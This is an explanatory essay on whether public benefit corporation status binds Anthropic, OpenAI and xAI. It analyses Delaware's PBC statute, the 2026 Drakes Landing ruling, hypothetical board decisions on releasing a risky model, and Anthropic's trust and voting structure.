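# Public benefit corporation status at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI: what it binds and what it reveals

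## What is a public benefit corporation, and when does a legal form bind the people who chose it?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with the state, names a public purpose that the directors must weigh against the stockholders' financial interests. The few publicly traded PBCs include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Two leading artificial intelligence developers, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI Group (which makes ChatGPT), are also PBCs. Elon Musk's xAI held a similar status in Nevada for about a year and then gave it up.

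Leaders of all three companies have warned in public that AI could end in catastrophe, and their choice of legal form may indicate how seriously they mean it. "Form choice is a governance signal," the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) writes in his lecture slides. How strong a signal it is depends on whether the form binds anyone, and that depends on what an ordinary company may already do.

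### How an ordinary Delaware company works

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, wherever they do business. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* puts the share at 68.2 percent of the Fortune 500. Delaware's statute and the rulings of its Court of Chancery therefore govern most of the companies relevant here.

Stockholders own the shares but do not run the business. They elect the directors, who hire and fire the executives. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders normally hold this election at an annual meeting. The Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* makes the board responsible for management and lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can also let one class of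 stock elect its own directors. Anthropic has done this for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and its stockholders, not for personal gain. It also means obeying the law, so a board may not have the company commit a crime even if the crime is profitable, and it must make a good-faith effort to monitor compliance. Care means critically reviewing the material facts before making a decision. Courts intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence, and a charter may excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not of loyalty.

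The business judgment rule limits how courts enforce these duties. If most of the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, a judge will not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out to be foolish.

### Why an ordinary board can already spend money on safety

If the board of an ordinary AI company held back a product for six months and spent $200 million testing it, a stockholder might sue over the lost revenue. He would almost certainly lose. He would have to show a conflict of interest, gross negligence or bad faith, and the directors could easily reply that a serious accident would lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers.

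Courts have upheld looser connections to profit than that one. In 2022 the Walt Disney Company at first kept quiet about a Florida bill that limited classroom teaching on sexual orientation and gender identity. After employees objected, the board held a special meeting and the company publicly opposed the bill. Florida's legislature then voted to dissolve the special tax district around Walt Disney World. A stockholder demanded internal records to look for wrongdoing, and the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected his demand in *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023). The judge wrote that a board may conclude that looking after its workforce is "rationally related" to long-term value, and courts do not question rational judgments of that kind. She also found that the purposes he gave for seeking the records were his lawyers' rather than his own, and that he had not shown "a credible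 basis" for suspecting mismanagement, which is the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, described the usual limit on directors' freedom in a passage that Delaware Lawyer (2022) reprints: directors must make stockholder welfare "their sole end" and may serve other interests only as a means to it. A board that funds safety because it thinks doing so will pay in the long run is on firm legal ground, but a board that records in its minutes that safety will never pay, and funds it anyway for humanity's sake, is not. Few boards would write that down, which is one reason the limit seldom restricts what they do.

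Public benefit status could matter when the risk is a really large disaster. In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that directors should weigh the harm their company does to the whole economy, because most investors own a slice of the whole market. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one firm. The opinion uses the textbook example of a factory with a cheap, dirty process, whose owners keep the savings while the neighbours breathe the smoke. AI accidents can work the same way. An ordinary board has to count harm that costs the company money, through lawsuits or lost sales, but the company can lose no more than everything it has. Any harm beyond that falls on other people and doesn't affect the stockholders' returns.

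The same opinion points to a remedy in the charter, which Delaware lets drafters use to narrow the company's purpose or change what its directors owe and to whom. An ordinary company could do this too, which weakens any claim that a founder who cared about the public had to choose a PBC.

An ordinary board also loses its discretion when it decides to sell the company. In the 1980s the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon favoured a bidder partly because he had agreed to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the directors had decided to sell, they had to get the stockholders the best price. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty. Gadinis gave a more recent example in an Associated Press report that Boston 25 News carried. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong man to police a public square, his offer was so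 far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

### What the benefit form adds

The form grew out of a certification scheme. B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, lets companies that complete its assessment and pay an annual fee call themselves B Corps. The label has no legal force, and a UCLA law professor told Engadget that B Lab came to want "something more permanent and more rooted in the law." B Lab worked with William H. Clark Jr., a Philadelphia lawyer, on a model statute and lobbied the states to adopt it.

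Maryland was the first state to pass a benefit corporation law. Its governor signed the bill on 13 April 2010, after votes of 44 to 0 and 135 to 5, and the law took effect that October. According to CSRwire's *Maryland First State in Union to Pass Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2010), the new benefit corporations were required to have a material positive impact on society, consider employees, the community and the environment, and report publicly against an established outside standard.

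Clark told Capital News Service that the law was needed because ordinary Maryland companies could consider only shareholders' interests, except in a change of control (*Maryland legalizes socially conscious businesses*, 2010). The Disney ruling shows that Delaware judges give boards considerably more room than that, so the form solves a smaller problem for a Delaware company than the one Clark described.

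Delaware passed its own version, which introduced the name "public benefit corporation" and took effect on 1 August 2013, according to H2O's online law casebook *Public Benefit Corporations*. Delaware requires less disclosure than Maryland did. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it must publish the report or measure itself against an outside standard only if its charter or bylaws require it.

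A PBC's charter must also name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, against the stockholders' financial interests. Ordinary corporation law otherwise still applies, including stockholders' right to vote. Stockholders could therefore replace a board that puts safety first at the next annual meeting, even if the board is protected from a lawsuit over that choice.

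For directors, then, the status works mostly as permission. As TIME pointed out about Anthropic, it makes it harder for stockholders to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. Ordinary boards already have wide discretion, so the extra permission matters only when safety costs more than the company could ever hope to recover, or when someone wants to buy the company. It has no effect on directors who don't want to use it. An article in Lawfare argues that the statements of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure that benefit corporations rely on will do little to stop a company that treats the public good as a pretext. Based on the statute's wording, that criticism looks right, at least for a company that adds no safeguards of its own.

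People often confuse PBCs with nonprofits and B Corps. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. A PBC can pay dividends like any other business and can make its founders very rich. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. A B Corp is any company certified by B Lab. A PBC doesn't need that certification, and the broadcaster CNA notes that no law requires a PBC to hire an independent auditor to check whether it is keeping to its mission.

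### Three tests of self-binding

Self-binding means restricting one's own later choices in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. People do it because they distrust their future selves. A founder who would give up profit for safety today may expect to feel differently in three years, with a rival ahead and investors applying pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test for Anthropic comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly." A legal form binds the people who chose it only if it still holds when they would rather abandon it. Whether it will hold depends on what it forbids, who can enforce it, and who can undo it.

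Whether a legal form binds the people who chose it depends first on what it forbids. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 stock offering, but the words had no legal force. Even if they had, a judge would have struggled to name a single product that they ruled out. By contrast, if a brewery's charter bars it from selling spirits, anyone who visits its shop can see a breach. A duty to balance interests is closer to the motto, because directors who choose profit after considering every interest have still weighed them all.

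Enforcement depends on who can sue and whether they would want to. Suppose a bakery's charter promises every unsold loaf to a shelter. If the shelter can sue, the bread will probably arrive. But if only the bakery's stockholders can sue, enforcement is left to people who save money when the promise is broken. Delaware's PBC law has a similar problem because it gives the right to sue to stockholders with a large enough holding, but not to the public.

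Whether a legal form binds the people who chose it also depends on whether they can undo it. Suppose a founder writes a promise to give away her company's profits into the charter, but keeps enough votes to amend the charter by herself. The promise will last only as long as she wants to keep it, and during that time she would give the profits away without it. If she handed those votes to trustees she couldn't dismiss, she would give up that control. According to *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, stockholders can drop PBC status by a simple majority, so it matters a great deal who holds the votes.

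A form that fails any one of these tests binds weakly, even if it does well on the others. A strict and enforceable rule does little if the person it restrains can easily repeal it. Even a founder who can cancel alone has to file an amendment, and may have to explain it to her staff and to reporters if they notice, though xAI's change of status stayed out of the news for at least a year. The same form can also bind one group while freeing another. PBC status can stop an investor from suing for more profit and leave a controlling founder as free as before. Only the investor gives something up in that case, though the arrangement may still be worth having if the founder means well.

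The table compares the three companies. The years in which Anthropic and xAI adopted the form come from Gadinis, and the purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI come from their charters, as quoted by CNA. OpenAI's purpose refers to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) reports that xAI's status has ended. Strictly, xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's name for the form, though the press calls it a PBC.

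| Company | State | Adopted | Stated purpose | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | 2021 | To "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" | PBC, preparing to sell shares to the public |
| OpenAI Group | Delaware | October 2025 | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | PBC under the OpenAI Foundation |
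| xAI | Nevada | 2023 | A positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole | Benefit status ended by May 2024 |

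## What must a public benefit corporation's directors do, and who can enforce it?

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law set out its rules for PBCs. Directors must weigh the public's interests, but they can largely decide how much weight to give them, and only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty. In July 2026, a Delaware court issued its first written decision on what PBC directors owe, and the directors won easily.

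### The purpose

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC must aim to produce a public benefit and to operate in a responsible and sustainable way. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, entities, communities or interests. Almost any effect counts, except effects on stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The section's examples range from religious to technological effects.

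The founders write the purpose themselves, and the section doesn't require an official to check whether it is ambitious or even measurable. Warby Parker's purpose, according to CNA, is to provide access to products and services for vision and eye health, and an outsider could measure some of its progress by counting the glasses it provides. A purpose as broad as Anthropic's, to benefit humanity, is harder to breach, because directors could defend either releasing a tool early so that people can use it or delaying it to avoid harm.

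Investors can't easily claim they didn't know the company was a PBC. It must state its status on stock certificates and in notices of stockholder meetings. If its name doesn't include "public benefit corporation" or the initials, it must also tell anyone to whom it issues shares, except in a registered public offering, where buyers get a prospectus.

### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit, but it does not rank the three or set a minimum for any of them. A board may therefore satisfy this duty whether it spends 1 percent of the company's budget on safety or 40 percent.

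Directors also don't have to achieve the company's stated purpose. Anthropic tells buyers in its prospectus that it cannot assure them it will do so, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). CNA reports that the company also warns in its filings that the board may not resolve conflicts between the three interests in the stockholders' favour. The statute does allow that, but it equally allows a board to resolve every conflict in the stockholders' favour, as long as it considers the other two interests first.

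Under section 365(b), a PBC's directors owe no duty under the benefit rules to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If a charter promises to benefit humanity, a person can sue the directors for breaking that promise only if they own enough stock. The section covers only duties that the benefit rules would otherwise create, so someone injured by a product can still bring whatever claim ordinary injury law allows.

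The same subsection contains the safe harbour, which treats a director as having met his fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if his decision was informed, disinterested and not "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." A judge applying this test looks at how the directors reached the decision and whether it was absurd, not whether they struck a good balance.

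Section 365(c) further protects directors by providing that owning stock doesn't by itself give them a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would at an ordinary company. A director with $1 billion of shares can therefore usually vote to release a product that will raise the share price and still count as disinterested.

The usual charter provision protecting directors from damages doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, and a company may generally pay a director's legal bills and damages only if he acted in good faith. Under section 365(c), if there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith for these purposes. So a director who never considered the public's interests would normally pay nothing himself.

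The charter can reverse that rule, which applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides." Founders could expose directors to personal liability for ignoring the public by adding one sentence to the charter.

### A report that the board marks itself

Section 366 requires a statement at least every two years. In it, the board must set out its objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of affected people, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses the result itself, and the section doesn't require an outside audit.

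Suppose an AI company adopts the objective of advancing safety research and measures it by the number of papers its staff publish. It could truthfully report that the number rose from 50 to 80 and leave out that it had cut testing before each release from six weeks to two. That report would probably satisfy the section. A bolder board might set the objective of never releasing a model without outside testing. If the company then released one without that testing, its own statement would give a stockholder good evidence against it, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend vague objectives.

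### Who may sue

Under Section 367, stockholders who sue to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2 percent. The requirement applies to every kind of suit, including derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. The H2O casebook notes that ordinary Delaware companies have no minimum holding for derivative suits. Section 367's minimum makes it harder for small stockholders to enforce the extra duty that PBC directors have.

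At a large private company, the 2 percent rule prevents nearly all shareholders from bringing a case on their own. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Two percent of that is $19.3 billion, so only a very large investor or a coalition of investors could have met the threshold.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Two percent of the company would be $35 billion of stock, so the $2 million threshold for listed companies applies instead. At the closing price that is 20,583 shares, which a hundred people with a little over $20,000 of stock each could hold together. OpenAI Group has not listed its shares,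 so plaintiffs still need 2 percent to enforce its directors' balancing duty.

A lower threshold lets more investors enforce the balancing duty, but it doesn't extend that right to anyone else. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, neither the hospital nor its patients can enforce the duty. Customers and employees without stock can't either, and none of the eight sections assigns enforcement to a regulator.

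The investors who can sue have little financial reason to do so on the hospital's behalf. Suppose someone with $2 million of Anthropic stock wins a case that makes the company give up $1 billion of revenue to make its products safer. His share of the lost revenue would be only about $1,140, too little to deter him, but he would make no money from winning, and his lawyers might cost more than his shares are worth. Lawyers sometimes take such cases for a share of the damages, but section 365(c) makes damages unlikely.

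A campaign group could get round this problem by buying $2 million of the stock, waiting for a decision it considered reckless, and suing. It would have to own the shares before the decision, because Delaware generally bars derivative suits by people who bought in afterwards, and it would have to meet the other rules for such suits. It could sell the shares later and recover most of its money, unless the price fell. Large index funds might have their own reason to sue. They own part of almost every listed company, so they lose money when one company harms the rest. That argument failed against Meta in 2024, but at a PBC the funds could at least point to a statute that requires directors to consider the people affected. I know of no law that would make either kind of investor sue, and whoever did would still have to get past the safe harbour.

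### *Drakes Landing*: the first ruling

For thirteen years, lawyers had to guess how judges would read these sections. According to CNA, the online marketplace Etsy cited legal uncertainty as one reason it did not become a PBC in 2017. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be, but says there is little case law on their directors' duties. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first written decision on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he assumed that the facts alleged in the stockholders' complaint were true.

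MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. It had issued more than $600 million in loans, and by late 2024 it seemed to be heading for profit. But its agreements with its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. It had hired a bank to raise up to $100 million by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the effort had failed.

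Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5 percent of its common stock, and two of Tilden Park's nominees sat on the board. On 30 January, one day before the deadline, the firms offered $20 million of new financing in return for the right to convert the old debt into stock at $2.04 a share, later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Converting the debt would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85 percent and reduce the other stockholders' stake from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

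The board accepted the terms provisionally, with Tilden Park's nominees abstaining, and asked three directors with no stake in the deal to review it. This committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for an offer that would dilute the other stockholders less. Bidders had nine days to submit terms. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million themselves, but the adviser turned them away.

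MPower's lawyer had recommended a stockholder vote, and the chief executive agreed with him. In March, investors who held more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and demand a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a stockholder vote. The two firms also gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

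Stockholders with nearly 30 percent of the common stock, well above the 2 percent threshold, sued the committee for breach of fiduciary duty and the two firms for helping it. At an ordinary company, the deal would have triggered the Revlon duty to seek the best price because it handed over control. Cook had to decide whether that duty also applied at a PBC.

His answer depends on separating what directors must do from how strictly a judge checks whether they did it. Delaware's courts have used the name *Revlon* for both. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue only the best price, because section 365(a) requires them to balance price against other interests. He left open whether judges should still review a PBC's change of control more strictly than its everyday decisions. Under such a review, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing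 fell outside the range of reasonableness. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, notes that he didn't work out what this would involve.

He didn't need to, because he found that the safe harbour protected the committee. The plaintiffs admitted that its members were disinterested, so the next question was whether they were informed. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about all three interests in section 365(a), so a plaintiff must allege facts showing that they didn't. The plaintiffs alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better offer, which concerns the stockholders' money. They alleged nothing about students or anyone else the deal affected.

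The opinion doesn't make clear whether a plaintiff must show that directors were uninformed about all three interests or only about one. Requiring all three would also hurt a stockholder who sues on the public's behalf. Directors who studied the revenue from a new AI model in detail but learned nothing about its dangers might then be protected, because they had informed themselves about one interest. A later judge could easily reject this reading of the opinion, since it fits poorly with a duty to balance the interests.

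The last part of the safe harbour excludes decisions that no person of sound judgment would approve. Cook compared this to the test for corporate waste, which is met only if a company got essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower had received money it urgently needed, so the plaintiffs couldn't meet that test.

The plaintiffs also argued that the committee had never balanced anything. Cook rejected this because they had raised it only in a later brief and had no facts to support it. Delaware lets stockholders demand a company's internal records before suing, but these plaintiffs hadn't done so. He added that a plaintiff could conceivably prove bad faith by showing that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, but that section 365(c) may block even that argument when the directors have no conflict. The defendants hadn't raised section 365(c), so he didn't decide the point.

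The claim against Tilden Park and King Street failed too. The safe harbour treats directors as having fulfilled their duties, so the two firms could not have assisted a breach. Some of Delaware's other protections only shield directors from paying damages, and an outsider who helped them breach their duties can still be liable. A PBC's safe harbour can therefore protect an investor who pushes a board into a deal. Cook dismissed the whole case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again.

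One trial judge's ruling supports only limited conclusions. The plaintiffs conceded a lot, and better-prepared ones might get further. Delaware's Supreme Court could also read the statute differently. Cook thought the committee would almost certainly have won under two protections that ordinary companies also have, so the benefit form may not have changed the result. Still, in the first test of the balancing duty, the directors who won had given two lenders control of the company, the plaintiffs were investors suing over their own losses, and nobody in court argued for the students' interests.

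### A risky release and a costly delay

The same rules would apply to an AI company's decision about a dangerous model. Alder and Birch are two hypothetical listed PBCs whose charters commit them to developing AI for humanity's benefit. Each has a new model that should earn $4 billion in its first six months. Tests suggest that either model could help a moderately skilled criminal break into hospital networks, and safety staff at both companies put the chance of a serious attack within a year at 5 percent.

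Alder's board discusses the model at two meetings. It reads the test results, hears the head of safety argue for a delay, and hears from doctors who want to use the model in their research. It then votes to release the model with extra monitoring and records its reasons in the minutes. Four months later, criminals use the model to shut down thirty hospitals.

Birch's board reviews the same evidence and holds its model back for a year. The company loses $8 billion in sales and its largest customer, and its shares fall by a third.

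An Alder stockholder sues the company's directors for sacrificing the public, and a Birch stockholder sues its directors for sacrificing investors. Both stockholders probably lose. The directors of each company studied the evidence on every side and had no conflicts of interest, and sensible people could disagree about whether a 5 percent risk is worth taking. Neither decision looks like waste, because Alder got revenue and Birch got a lower risk of disaster.

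Birch's directors might well have won at an ordinary company too, unless they had admitted in their minutes that the delay would never pay for itself. OpenAI has since made a similar decision. CNA reports that it scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 amid security concerns. OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by requiring directors to consider only the mission on such questions.

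Alder's stockholder would have a better case if the chief executive, who sits on the board, were due a $50 million bonus if the model came out by June. He would no longer be disinterested, so the safe harbour wouldn't cover his vote and he would also lose the protection of section 365(c). If most of the directors had similar bonuses, the judge would probably apply Delaware's strictest test, under which the directors generally have to prove that the decision was fair. Alder could avoid the problem by leaving the decision to directors without bonuses, much as MPower did with its committee.

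Or suppose Alder's directors approved the release by email in ten minutes and nobody opened the safety report. They could hardly claim to be informed. Even then, unless the court applied a stricter standard, the stockholder would have to show gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness. If he won, Alder's charter would probably excuse the directors from damages, since most charters do so for carelessness and, under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as anything worse than that. He could ask the judge to order Alder to withdraw the model, but the hospitals would already have shut down. A board that knowingly broke the law would be in much more trouble, as it would be at any company.

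A board that looked only at revenue would be easier to sue than Alder's, if the stockholder could get the minutes. But it could protect itself by spending half an hour on the safety report and recording the discussion. The balancing duty requires roughly that much. The duty has some value because it gives safety staff a reason to insist on being heard and creates a record that investors may later obtain, but it doesn't require the directors to do what the safety staff recommend.

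### Is protection enough?

Supporters of the form can reply that it is meant to free well-meaning directors, and that *Drakes Landing* shows it does. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility." All three writers are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which has an interest in the subject because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it among the company's lawyers, but the court's opinion supports their reading.

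The protection is most valuable when a company is for sale. Suppose one bidder offers $500 billion for an AI developer and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $450 billion and will keep it. Under the Revlon duty, an ordinary board that has decided to sell control must take the higher offer if both are equally likely to go through, even if the lower bidder would be a more responsible owner. A PBC's board can choose the lower bidder for that reason, even though its stockholders give up $50 billion. Before *Drakes Landing*, some lawyers thought judges might still apply a version of the Revlon duty to PBCs, so a director who chose the lower bid would have been taking a bigger legal risk.

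Legal protection for directors can matter even if nobody sues. Directors often follow their lawyers' advice, and a cautious lawyer may warn against a decision that would probably survive in court. A statute that requires directors to consider the public helps a director who wants to delay a product for the public's sake. It may also help her answer colleagues who claim that the law requires them to put profit first. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because boards rarely publish their arguments.

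I don't expect the sale of a healthy company to be the usual test for Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters through the Class F share, so a sale they oppose is unlikely. A shortage of cash could put the board under more pressure. Anthropic spends tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Los Angeles Times, and could one day need rescuing, as MPower did. Its directors could then accept worse terms from an investor who would leave the safety work alone or give control to one who wouldn't, and the safe harbour would probably protect them either way.

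PBC status therefore permits directors to do much more than it requires of them, and much depends on who chooses them. At an ordinary PBC, the stockholders choose the directors and bear the financial cost of caution. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given much of that power to bodies without an ordinary investor's interest in profit, which may protect the public more than anything in sections 361 to 368.

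## What does Anthropic's charter commit it to?

Anthropic's charter barely constrains its conduct. The purpose clause is one sentence long and doesn't forbid any particular product, customer or experiment. The voting clauses matter more because they determine who chooses the directors who interpret that sentence. Outside investors have almost no say in choosing directors. An independent trust and the seven co-founders share nearly all of that power, though the trust's share is smaller than it first appears.

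### The purpose clause

In 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Later charters replaced that ending with "the long term benefit of humanity." Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, compared the versions up to 2024, using copies that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. The charter of 7 May 2026 keeps the newer wording, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

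The clause's old ending echoed Delaware's statute, whose examples of public benefits include cultural and technological ones. The new ending lets directors defend a release or a delay by citing benefits they expect decades from now. A stockholder might have to wait that long for evidence that they were wrong, so the change probably made the clause harder to enforce.

Most of the clause's restraint has to come from the word "responsibly", but it is hard to find conduct that this word alone rules out. Releasing a powerful model without testing it would surely be irresponsible, but directors who did that would already struggle to show that they had informed themselves, as the safe harbour requires. Suppose a defence ministry offers $5 billion for a model that helps select targets. One director thinks democracies need such tools before their enemies have them, and another thinks no responsible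 company would sell one. Both can appeal to the charter, and a judge would have no way to choose between them.

If Anthropic's board concluded that nobody could build advanced AI safely, it could delay a model for years. But if it gave up building AI altogether, a stockholder could object that the company's stated purpose is to develop it. The directors could answer that they had balanced that purpose against the interests of the people affected, and they would probably win.

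Anthropic has turned down some business. It told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. Both choices fit the charter's purpose clause, but the clause would also allow Anthropic to sell a video generator or offer Mythos Preview without those limits.

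The company gives more detail in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which measures its progress against five goals:

- researchers solve the technical problems of AI safety;
- AI safety becomes a universal practice, backed by law;
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability;
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing;
- everyone shares in AI's benefits.

These goals describe the world Anthropic wants, so they are poor tests of how it behaves. Congress could pass or reject a strong safety law whether or not Anthropic cut corners that year. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, acknowledges part of this in her foreword, writing that Anthropic controls some of the outcomes directly and can reach others only with the help of governments and other organisations.

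The report goes beyond what the statute requires. Anthropic has published it, included closing comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and promised a new one every year instead of every two.

### Why Anthropic added a trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it acknowledged that the benefit form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but doesn't make them accountable to anyone except stockholders or give them a reason to care about the public. Because stockholders can remove her, a director may still think mostly about their interests, especially if the company pays her in stock.

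Anthropic's argument relies on externalities, which are effects on outsiders, like the factory smoke in the Meta ruling. The company expected AI's externalities to be exceptionally large, including threats to national security and to humanity, and thought that law and custom had not yet adapted. It therefore wanted "a different kind of stockholder", one that would elect directors but wouldn't profit from the company's success.

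Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company worked with outside lawyers to redesign the committee as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It then amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

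*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the arrangement as a "purpose trust". The paper is by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, two Wilson Sonsini partners and a Yale law professor who helped to draft the arrangement. In an ordinary trust, trustees might look after a house for three grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees neglect it. A purpose trust serves a goal and has no such beneficiaries. Only Anthropic itself, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can enforce this one. Members of the public cannot sue the trustees for being too timid, just as they cannot sue the directors.

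The trustees' goal matches the company's. They must make sure that Anthropic balances profit, its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Trustees who insisted on safety regardless of profit and those other interests would arguably be breaking their own rules.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information and resources they reasonably need for their work, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also give them advance notice of certain major actions,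 which helps them object in time but doesn't let them veto the release of a model.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in the November listing, raising $81.3 billion. The prospectus describes five classes of stock.

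| Class | Holder | Votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote, including the election of the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General stockholder matters, with one vote per share | Full |
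| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Full |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote however many Class A shares the company issues. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to vote the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four people can therefore outvote all other investors. Power is still spread more widely than at SpaceX, where the recent share sale concentrated it in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times. Founders can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, by selling too many shares or for misconduct that counts as "cause".

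The Class F share pays nothing, but its owners have a large financial stake in Anthropic. At the end of September, the seven founders together held about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, according to figures Financial Express took from the amended prospectus. Those were worth about $165 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which would leave them about $33 billion. The trustees have no financial stake, which is why it matters how many directors they can choose in practice.

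The Trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The other stockholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which AP expects the founders to control. This requirement is the exception to the prospectus's statement that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors. The Tech Portal reports simply that the Trust elects four of the seven directors.

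Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can choose most of the board, according to a Reuters report on KSL, a Utah news site. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, which limits the Trust's power to choose directors.

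Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a new model for six months, and the founders want to release it. The three directors whom the Trust alone elects vote for the delay, the three whom the founders elect vote against it, and the seventh decides. Neither side can replace her alone, because only the Trust can nominate her successor and the nominating committee must agree. Each side can block the other's candidate, so the seat will probably go to someone both can accept. That may be sensible, but it gives the Trust less power than the 2023 plan Morley and colleagues described, under which the Trust would eventually elect three of five directors.

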